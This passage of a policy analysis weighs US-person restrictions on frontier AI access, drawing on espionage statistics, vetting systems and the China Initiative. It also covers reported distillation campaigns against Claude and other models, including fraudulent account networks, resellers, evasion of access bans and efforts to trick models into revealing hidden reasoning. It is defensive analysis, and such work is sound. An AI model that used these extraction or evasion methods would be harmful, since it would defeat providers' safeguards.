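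Kraus accepts that a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal trade secrets, but argues that companies can guard against this with better cybersecurity and vetting. He adds that China is already so close behind that it has little to gain from copying American methods. This second argument is weaker, because a rival a few months behind could use stolen methods to close the gap, and an unreleased model may be well ahead of anything the public can measure. His point about what Chinese researchers contribute is stronger. Just Security cites MacroPolo's finding that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. China presumably wants them back, and it runs recruitment programmes such as Qiming for that purpose.

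It is much harder to estimate how many would leave. Kraus cites a survey about a proposed four-year limit on student visas. Among international students who planned to finish a doctorate and stay in the United States, 18% said they would definitely not have come under such a rule and 31% said they probably would not have. The survey concerned a different policy, and people who say they would leave or stay away often don't. Some observers expected international enrolment to fall sharply in 2025, but according to Kraus, early government figures suggested a milder effect. The June order was too brief to provide much evidence of how researchers would respond to a permanent rule.

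The effect of losing foreign employees also depends on where they go. A British engineer who returned to London would be a loss to her American employer, but she would probably work in an allied country's industry. A Chinese engineer who returned to Beijing might strengthen the companies that the restriction was meant to hold back. The government worries most about Chinese employees, but their departure could also help China's AI industry the most. A ban on all foreign staff would put both engineers' jobs at risk. They would have much less reason to leave if the rule limited only who can copy weights or run the most dangerous tests, because they could continue most of their work.

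## Foreign influence among citizens and permanent residents

Barring foreign persons from a model protects it well against spies only if legal status is a fair guide to whom someone might work for. Yu Xin Kang had a US green card, so she was a US person under the export rules. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes her as a Chinese intelligence officer. Kang carried documents from New Orleans to Beijing for an American who was spying for China. The FBI arrested her in 2008, and she was sentenced to 18 months in prison.

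### Motives and recruitment

Herbig wrote her report for PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre that has collected cases of espionage by US citizens since the 1980s. Of the 67 citizens in its database who began spying between 1990 and 2015, 25 did so only or mainly for money and 24 out of loyalty to another country or cause. Ten acted mainly out of resentment, usually over how an employer had treated them, and seven mainly to please someone.

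People without foreign origins can still be loyal to a foreign cause. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst from a wealthy American family, spied for Cuba for 30 years with his wife, Gwendolyn. They admired Fidel Castro and took no payment. Benjamin Bishop, a retired army officer with a top secret clearance, was 59 when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defence conference in Hawaii. They became lovers, and he told her secrets about nuclear war plans and missile defence. A judge sentenced him to just over seven years in prison.

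Officials also worry about pressure from abroad, such as threats to an engineer's parents or the foreign intelligence laws that the Pentagon raised in March as a concern about Anthropic's staff. Coercion was not the main motive for any of the 67 spies in Herbig's study, and it played some part in only two cases. People who spy under threat may be harder to catch, but these figures are not evidence that coercion is common. A US-person restriction would also miss much of the problem, because it would still allow access to green card holders who remain Chinese citizens under Chinese law and to naturalised Americans with parents in Shanghai.

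A check at hiring can't detect foreign influence that begins later. Half of the 67 were 40 or older when they began spying. Korbein Schultz, a US citizen and Army intelligence analyst, already had a top secret clearance when a contact posing as a consulting client approached him online. The contact had ties to the Chinese government, and Schultz sold him dozens of military documents for about $42,000. In 2025 a judge sentenced Schultz to seven years in prison.

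### What the espionage counts show

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh 2021) is a broader count made for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours more immigration. It uses court records, government press releases and news reports to list everyone identified as having spied on American soil from 1990 to 2019, whether against the government or a company. The list includes people awaiting trial and people who had fled.

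| Count | Total | Born in the United States | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbig: US citizens who began spying in 1990–2015 | 67 | 44 (66%) | 23 (34%), all naturalised |
| Nowrasteh: all cases | 1,485 | 583 (39%) | 890 (60%) |
| Nowrasteh: without arms-export cases | 670 | 296 (44%) | 374 (56%) |
| Nowrasteh: people who spied for China | 276 | 65 (24%) | 211 (76%), including 171 born in China |

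The third row is more useful than the second because more than half of Nowrasteh's 1,485 "spies" had broken arms export law. Of those, 281 had supplied people in Mexico, probably drug cartels and other criminals, and few readers would call that espionage.

Excluding the arms cases, he puts the yearly chance of being caught spying at about 1 in 5.3 million for people born abroad and 1 in 25.8 million for people born in the United States. This nearly fivefold difference may understate the gap for immigrants who live and work in the country, because he counts tourists and other temporary visitors in the foreign-born population. Foreign birth is therefore a risk factor, at least for being caught.

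However, a US-person restriction doesn't sort people by birthplace. Mozaffar Khazaee, who tried to send Iran material about the F-35 fighter's engines, was a US citizen born in Iran. Nowrasteh counts him as foreign-born, but a US-person restriction would have given him access. At least 44% of the spies in the third row, and at least 24% of those who spied for China, were US persons because they were born in the United States. The true shares must be higher, since they also include foreign-born US persons such as Khazaee, but birthplace alone isn't enough to work out how much higher.

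Herbig's database contains only citizens, so it can't show how often green-card holders or people on work visas spy. A third of the recent spies in it were naturalised, though naturalised Americans made up only about 6% of citizens in 2010. Secrecy News reported a similar split from PERSEREC's 2008 study, in which 65% were native-born. Someone who thinks foreign background matters can fairly cite these numbers, but they don't support a US-person restriction, which treats naturalised and native-born citizens alike.

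Both counts also miss anyone the authorities quietly sent home or never caught. Nowrasteh notes that the government rarely prosecuted Israeli spies in the mid-1990s, although it believed there were many. He also suspects that many of China's spies are amateurs, who are easier to catch than professionals. When the FBI puts more agents on Chinese cases, it will find more Chinese spies even if their number hasn't changed. Neither count covers the years since 2019, during which AI companies have become much more attractive targets.

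### Two engineers and a furniture importer

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models. While still at Google, he became involved with a Chinese company that offered to make him its chief technology officer. He then founded another Chinese company and applied to a government-sponsored talent programme.

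In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said he had taken the material for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He let the theft convictions stand, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

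Ding received a sentence of one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The term "Chinese national" describes Ding's citizenship, not his immigration status. If he had a green card, he was a US person and the restriction would have allowed him access. People who want to keep foreign staff out of AI companies can still cite his case.

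Xiaoqing Zheng, a US citizen who worked on turbines at General Electric, did something similar. He hid company files in the code of a sunset photograph and emailed it to himself. A jury convicted him in 2022 of conspiring to commit economic espionage, and he received a two-year sentence. His case resembles Ding's in most of the ways that matter to an employer, since both men were trusted engineers who copied files and had business interests in China that conflicted with their loyalty to their employers.

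Kang worked for the spy Tai-Shen Kuo, a naturalised American from Taiwan who ran a furniture import business in Louisiana. Kuo had no access to secrets himself, so he found people who did, including Gregg Bergersen, a navy veteran and weapons analyst at the Pentagon. Kuo took him to Las Vegas, paid for his gambling and promised him a future job. Bergersen gave Kuo secret information about planned arms sales to Taiwan, thinking it was going to the Taiwanese government. Herbig reports that Bergersen received nearly five years in prison. Kuo was sentenced to more than 15 years, but a court later cut this to five because he had cooperated.

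Kuo's method of working through an accomplice with access is common. In Herbig's full database, which goes back to 1947, 62 people had no security clearance when they began spying, and 21 of them used such an accomplice. A foreign service that can't place its own engineer near a model can try to recruit an American who is already there. A company that bars its foreign staff removes some possible agents but makes the remaining staff more valuable targets.

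### Screening 5,000 employees

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees, five of whom act for a foreign state. It screens everyone for signs of foreign influence, and the screen flags 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

- Agents flagged: 5 × 90% = 4.5
- Innocent employees flagged: 4,995 × 5% ≈ 250

Although the screen is very accurate for a tool of its kind, fewer than 2% of the people it flags are agents, because there are almost a thousand innocent employees for every agent.

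If the company instead barred its 1,500 foreign persons, who include three of the five agents, it would stop those three but also exclude 1,497 innocent people. Only 0.2% of the people excluded would be agents. As a screen, the nationality bar in this example would catch 60% of agents and wrongly flag 30% of everyone else.

| Measure | People flagged or excluded | Agents among them | Innocent people per agent |
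|---|---|---|---|
| Screen all 5,000 | 254 | 4.5 | 55.5 |
| Bar all 1,500 foreign persons | 1,500 | 3 | 499 |
| Screen all 5,000, then check those flagged a second time | 17 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Screen only the 100 people who can copy weights, one of whom is an agent | 6 | 0.9 | 5.5 |

The third row assumes that the second check is as accurate as the first and makes different mistakes. In practice, two checks that both look at foreign relatives would tend to flag the same innocent people. The approach in the fourth row protects only the weights, but it leaves the company with about six people to investigate, few enough for a small security team to do it properly.

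These numbers are invented, and 90% is probably too high. Bishop lied on his disclosure forms, and an interviewer who asked Bergersen about China would have learned little, because he didn't know he was helping China. If the screen caught only two of the five agents, the bar would catch more. A company that wanted above all to prevent even one theft might then prefer the bar, despite its drawbacks. But an investigation can clear an employee whom the screen flags, while a foreign engineer excluded by the bar can only wait for a green card or a licence.

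### How security clearances judge foreign influence

The federal government already vets several million people for access to classified information. A 2017 directive called SEAD-4 sets the criteria in 13 guidelines, on matters such as debt, drug use and criminal conduct. Under Guideline B, which covers foreign influence, officials consider whether an applicant's relatives, friends, property or business interests abroad could divide the applicant's allegiance or expose them to pressure. They look at which country is involved and how close the tie is, and weigh these against the applicant's ties to the United States. For most applicants, officials would be seriously concerned about a brother in the Chinese army but not about a cousin in Toronto.

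Applicants for a security clearance fill in a long questionnaire about their relatives, travel, foreign contacts and finances. For a top secret clearance, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them. Automated checks of criminal, financial and other records continue for as long as the person holds the clearance. Before it introduced these checks, the government reinvestigated clearance holders only every five or ten years.

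Security clearance vetting takes more account of actual ties than a nationality rule does, but it is slow. In late 2024, a top secret clearance for a contractor took about eight months on average, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. An engineer hired to work on a new model could still be waiting for clearance when open-weight models catch up with it. A full investigation cost the sponsoring agency more than $5,000 in the early 2020s, but an AI company would lose far more by paying an engineer who couldn't start work. Clearances are also generally open only to US citizens, so the existing system can't vet most of the people a US-person restriction excludes.

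Vetting also misses people. At least 37 of the 67 recent spies in Herbig's data held a clearance when they began spying. Bishop's clearance required him to report foreign contacts, so he reported his lover under a masculine version of her name. These failures don't prove that vetting is useless, because people with clearances have the most to sell and nobody knows how many would-be spies the process has turned away or deterred.

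### What a private company may do

An AI company can adopt parts of this system. Just Security proposes three levels of vetting based on the harm an employee could do. For most staff, the company would check only their immigration status and government watchlists. Those who use unreleased models or run dangerous tests would also face a review of "substantive contacts", a test from the State Department's arms rules. This test covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there. The few people who could move weights or disable a model's safeguards would answer a detailed questionnaire based on SEAD-4 and undergo continuous checks.

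This would be much more precise than a US-person restriction, and it could also apply to citizens. But a company can't search intelligence files for an applicant's name, and federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. In California, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must disclose the scope of the inquiry, get written consent and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

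Just Security suggests that the government could keep such information and advise the company whether to give someone access. That would solve the company's legal problem but leave the employee with less protection than an applicant for a clearance, who normally receives written reasons for a denial and can appeal. An engineer who lost her access on secret advice might never learn that an official had confused her with someone else, and the proposal includes no way for her to challenge the decision.

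Screening for foreign contacts would also flag immigrants far more often than other staff. In Herbig's recent group, 22 of the 23 naturalised spies had relatives abroad, but so do many naturalised Americans who are not spies. A company that relied heavily on relatives abroad would be using a close proxy for national origin, and could break discrimination law and waste its investigators' time.

### The China Initiative

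The best American evidence on the harm from looking for foreign influence in one group comes from the China Initiative, the Justice Department's programme from 2018 to 2022 to prosecute Chinese espionage and technology theft. Nowrasteh found that, by the end of 2019, it had prosecuted 30 people who had been on American soil. The department included some cases it had started years before the programme. Of the 30 people, 21 were born in China and four in the United States, and none of those four was of Chinese descent. Two of the four were retired intelligence officers who tried to sell defence secrets, one was a State Department employee, and one was a professor who hid his link with a Chinese university.

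Twelve of the 30 faced charges of economic espionage or conspiring to steal trade secrets. Others faced charges such as smuggling, visa fraud or filing a false tax return. By late 2021, MIT Technology Review had counted about 150 defendants under the programme, including people abroad. Nearly 90% were of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors had convicted only about a quarter of the defendants, partly because many never came to the United States for trial.

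The department had meanwhile prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese funding or jobs, and several of these cases collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. The department ended the programme the next month, saying it had found no bias in its decisions but that the programme had created a harmful perception of unequal treatment.

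An earlier study gives some reason to suspect that racial bias is more than a perception. In *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, Kim (2018) examined Economic Espionage Act prosecutions and concluded that as many as one in five Asian Americans accused of spying may have been innocent, compared with 11% of defendants with Western names. He inferred innocence from the lack of an espionage conviction, which is weak evidence because prosecutors can fail to prove a true charge. Ding's espionage counts failed in that way, although the theft was real. Kim also warns that racial bias may not be the whole explanation.

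The harm spread beyond the defendants. In 2023 the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues published a survey of about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent at American universities, in which 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Academics with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and many who think about leaving will stay. But an AI company that screened its Chinese-born staff with similar suspicion could expect some of its best researchers to feel the same way, including many who are US citizens.

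### Limits on what anyone can copy

Two-person approval, logging and limits on copying weights protect a model without relying on judgments about anyone's loyalties. They work equally well against a Chinese agent, a resentful American and someone manipulated through a romantic relationship.

According to the indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. The uploads went on for about a year. Prosecutors also said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make him appear to be there while he was in China. A log is of little use unless someone reads it and compares it with other records. A system that prevented files from leaving the company's network would have been better still.

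These controls protect weights much better than know-how. Memory accounted for 14% of the known methods by which the recent spies Herbig studied captured information. Nobody can memorise the weights of a frontier model, but an engineer can easily remember which training methods worked and which failed. Companies can reduce this risk by telling fewer people about each method, though research slows down when colleagues can't discuss their work. Vetting is more useful for protecting know-how, because no technical control can stop someone from talking.

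A foreign agent who administers the controls could approve a false transfer or delete the logs. The company could divide the work so that no administrator can both approve transfers and delete logs. It would probably have few enough administrators to vet them as thoroughly as the government vets people for top secret work, and to repeat the checks after hiring.

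## Distillation through permitted accounts

Limits on copying files protect a model's weights, but a competitor can also learn from the model's outputs, which every customer receives. In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong model (the teacher), saves its answers, and trains a second model (the student) on the prompt-answer pairs. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They object when a competitor distils their models without permission, usually through thousands of accounts that look ordinary.

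### How a student learns from answers

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Basic distillation adjusts the student's weights so that it assigns high probabilities to the tokens the teacher actually wrote. It does this by minimising the following quantity:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log p_θ(yᵢ,ₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ,₁, …, yᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

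- N is the number of prompt-and-answer pairs, and xᵢ is the i-th prompt.
- yᵢ,ₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer to that prompt.
- θ stands for the student's weights.
- p_θ is the probability the student gives to that token, given the prompt and the teacher's answer up to that point.

If the student assigns a 10% probability to the token the teacher wrote, that token adds about 2.3 to the sum. At 90%, it adds about 0.1.

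A student model can be trained on the teacher's answers without access to its weights, which weakens the argument that access to a model amounts to a release of its technology. Who sent the prompts doesn't affect the training either, so an answer that a US citizen collected in Ohio is as useful as the same answer collected in Beijing.

According to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, distillation can greatly improve a student model's coding, data analysis, logical reasoning and tool use. The company's own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than Chinese laboratories had collected. It also found that a student model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities from answers that hardly mention those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

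The teacher's safeguards do not carry over in the same way, because the student's developer can leave refusals out of the training data. A student also can't learn facts that never appear in the teacher's answers, and it may copy the teacher's mistakes.

Many models reason in writing before they answer. This reasoning includes steps that the final answer leaves out, so it is especially useful for training, and OpenAI and Anthropic now give customers only a summary. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, OpenAI trained some copies of a student model on the teacher's full reasoning and others on the summaries and final answers that users see. The copies trained on the full reasoning generally did much better on hacking benchmarks. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes the answers less useful to a rival, but this comparison doesn't show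 how much a student gains from summaries alone.

### The reported campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) was the first detailed account of Chinese campaigns against Claude. The company said that three laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which gives a student model scores to learn from as well as text to copy. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

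Anthropic said it identified the laboratories from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Outsiders can't check the underlying records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models.

OpenAI had made similar accusations in a letter to a House committee on 12 February. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes it as saying that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation. Taipei Times (2026) adds that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" and reported "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* says Google reported a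 single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model.

In June, Anthropic told lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September, it attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, a period that partly overlaps with the first. It also named Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training. One of those customers, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data, believing it was going to Moonshot's Kimi.

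OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in early July and aimed to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption. OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

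In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also issued a joint advisory accusing six firms of distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about it. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the allegations and called distillation a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to Anthropic's September claims.

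### What 670 exchanges per account implies

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. If each account had lasted a month, that would be about 22 prompts a day, which a busy office worker might easily send. The table shows the same calculation for other campaigns, using the companies' rounded figures.

| Campaign against Claude | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account | Per account per day |
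|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | Unknown | 670 | Unknown |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 | 860 |
| Z.ai, June | 770,000 | 273 | 10 | 2,800 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot, customers' requests passed to Claude | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 56 | 6 |

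A limit of 100 exchanges a day would have missed the average account in several of these campaigns. Alibaba's accounts stood out more on the busiest day, with one exchange every 100 seconds around the clock, but a legitimate customer running automated coding agents could send as many. Usage also varied more than these averages show. According to the February report, Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, or more than 3,400 each on average.

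The prompts can look harmless too. Anthropic gives the example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Such a request becomes a sign of distillation when tens of thousands of variations come from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A provider has to compare accounts to see this pattern, and resellers make that harder by mixing distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

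A rule that checks only who opened an account makes no use of this evidence, because the check happens before the first prompt, when a distiller's account looks the same as any other. It also misses accounts that change hands later. The resellers often used access keys stolen from legitimate companies, and those companies would already have passed the check.

### What a US-person restriction adds

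Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the laboratories were already evading an access ban. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes the grey market that helps Chinese users get around the ban. Brokers supply foreign phone numbers and forged identity documents, and agents sometimes travel to low-income countries to recruit real people who can pass an identity check. Students, programmers and hobbyists use the same market, so it would survive even if the laboratories stopped buying.

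Under a US-person restriction, brokers couldn't use those foreign recruits. They would need Americans, green-card holders or stolen American identities, all of which would probably cost more. If each recruit charged $500, replacing 24,000 accounts would cost $12 million. But about 310 accounts could collect 16 million answers in 60 days if each were as busy as Alibaba's on its busiest day, and recruiting their owners would cost only about $155,000.

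Distillation is easier to spot when it runs through fewer, busier accounts, so the restriction would be most useful to a provider that already watches for it. The restriction could also deter people from helping distillers, since more of those helpers would be within reach of American prosecutors.

The restriction would do much less to stop permitted customers from passing on a model's answers. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. The transcripts came from people who had used Claude through other companies' apps or routing services, which logged and sold the exchanges. An American using such a service for ordinary work could unknowingly supply training data to a Chinese laboratory. MiniMax set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, through a shell company that hid the connection to MiniMax. If MiniMax had organised the shell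 company in Delaware, the shell would have counted as a US person.

Barring foreign staff would close another possible channel, but none of the published accounts describes a laboratory relying on a foreign employee at an American company. An employee who can read a model's full reasoning could take better training data than an ordinary customer sees. AI companies therefore have good reason to guard stored reasoning as carefully as weights, including from American staff.

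Uren thinks the June order probably would have prevented distillation, but only because nobody could use the models. The order applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and restricting only the newest models leaves older ones available to distill. Anthropic's count for Alibaba concerns two older models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and covers May to July, which includes the 18 days of the order.

### Comparing the defences

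Providers have several ways to make distillation harder that don't depend on nationality.

| Defence | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | February's accounts averaged 670 exchanges each | Distillers can spread requests over more accounts |
| Pattern detection | Anthropic caught MiniMax before it released the model it was training | New accounts replace banned ones |
| Shared warnings | Other companies confirmed some of Anthropic's findings | Companies fear breaking antitrust law |
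| Contract terms | The February campaigns broke Anthropic's terms | Hard to enforce against a laboratory in China |
| Withheld reasoning | Students did better with full reasoning than with summaries | Some attempts to extract the reasoning succeed |

Pattern detection has led to the most bans. 新智元 reports that OpenAI has banned up to tens of thousands of coordinated accounts in a week and removes whole networks at once. But the number of bans doesn't show how many answers the accounts had already collected. Just Security notes that when Anthropic banned accounts in the campaigns it reported in February, others replaced them within hours. Alibaba likewise switched to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic closed a first pool of nearly 5,000.

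Withholding reasoning makes each answer less useful for distillation, so it works even against accounts the provider hasn't spotted. Laboratories have responded by trying to trick models into revealing it. One tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and Anthropic says the vast majority failed. The laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign, so a low success rate in such a test is not very reassuring. Hiding reasoning also prevents honest customers from checking how the model reached its answer.

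The best evidence that a defence changed a laboratory's behaviour comes from Z.ai. The laboratory tried to distil Fable's hacking abilities but gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos, which is not open to the public. Both cases support restricting dangerous abilities or vetting customers, and neither depended on a nationality test.

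Z.ai's switch also shows why companies need to warn each other. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, companies have shared some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but uncertainty about antitrust law limits what they exchange. The article recommends guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, like their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information. Narrow sharing about fraudulent accounts would probably be lawful anyway, but company lawyers are likely to be cautious without such guidance.

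The NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could spoil the student model's training data, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies say that Chinese companies try to detect such countermeasures by checking the quality of the data they collect.

Contract terms are more useful against a company with something to lose in the United States than against a small reseller with a false name and no operations or stock listing there. Anthropic pointed out to lawmakers that Alibaba has American operations and a listing on the New York Stock Exchange.

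### Action in Washington

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, issued a memorandum on distillation. AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that he accused foreign entities based mainly in China of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. He promised that the administration would share information with AI companies, develop best practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but the memorandum imposed no penalties.

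The government already has a stronger tool, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, known as the Entity List. Reuters reported in mid-June that the department was due to add more than 100 Chinese companies to it, including DeepSeek. According to Uren, the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Axios reported in August that officials were complaining more loudly about distillation and could still use the list.

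Congress has at least three relevant bills:

- U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would require the government to identify the laboratories responsible and their account suppliers, publish a list of attackers, and consider them for the Entity List. It would also allow the President to freeze their property. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 in April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*.
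- U.S. Congress' *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) is a Senate bill with two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. It went to the Banking Committee on 5 August.
- The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill from October, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance against distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

None of the three bills is known to have become law. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the first. OpenAI also called for legislation and tighter export controls that month. Like the Remote Access Security Act, all three will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them before then.

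The first bill is aimed at companies that distil models and those that help them, so it would not affect a hospital in Toronto. But it still has to separate theft from normal research. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the bill's aim but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate work. NIST would face the same problem under the October bill. It would first have to define a distillation attack, as Johnson (2026) points out in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. The distinction is also awkward for American companies, because several face lawsuits from writers, artists and publishers who say the companies trained models on their work without permission.

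Sanctions would also come too late for models whose weights are already public. Other laboratories can build on an open-weight student model without querying the teacher model. Some American companies have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and Just Security warns that sanctions could disrupt their businesses too.

### How much Chinese progress depends on distillation

The NSA, CISA and the FBI call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Anthropic wrote in February that the companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. It uses this claim to defend export controls on chips against the argument that Chinese progress proves the controls have failed. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai think the American campaign reflects unease about China's advances, especially in open-source AI.

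The Just Security article, published in the spring, favours sanctions but accepts that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory. The much larger numbers published since then only partly fill that gap. They show that the laboratories value answers from American models enough to go to great trouble for them, but not how good the laboratories' own models would be without them. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the collected answers, and only the laboratories have everything needed to do so.

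The government's evidence has problems too. The September advisory says that DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But those two models came out in August and September 2025, so neither could have contributed to the original version of R1, which came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong.

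Kratsios claimed on 22 July that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he didn't explain how the government knew, and that Moonshot did not reply to a request for comment. The agencies repeated the claim in September. Because of the June order, Fable had been available to the public for less than four weeks in total by 22 July. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but they can't account for most of the work on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

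Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to interpret. AISI found that it matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, although Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos. Moonshot may have developed those abilities largely by itself. It may also have got them indirectly by distilling Fable 5, which shares Mythos 5's underlying model, since Anthropic's research suggests that general reasoning can carry over into hacking. If the second explanation is right, keeping Mythos 5 from foreigners would have protected its abilities only as long as nobody could distil Fable 5.
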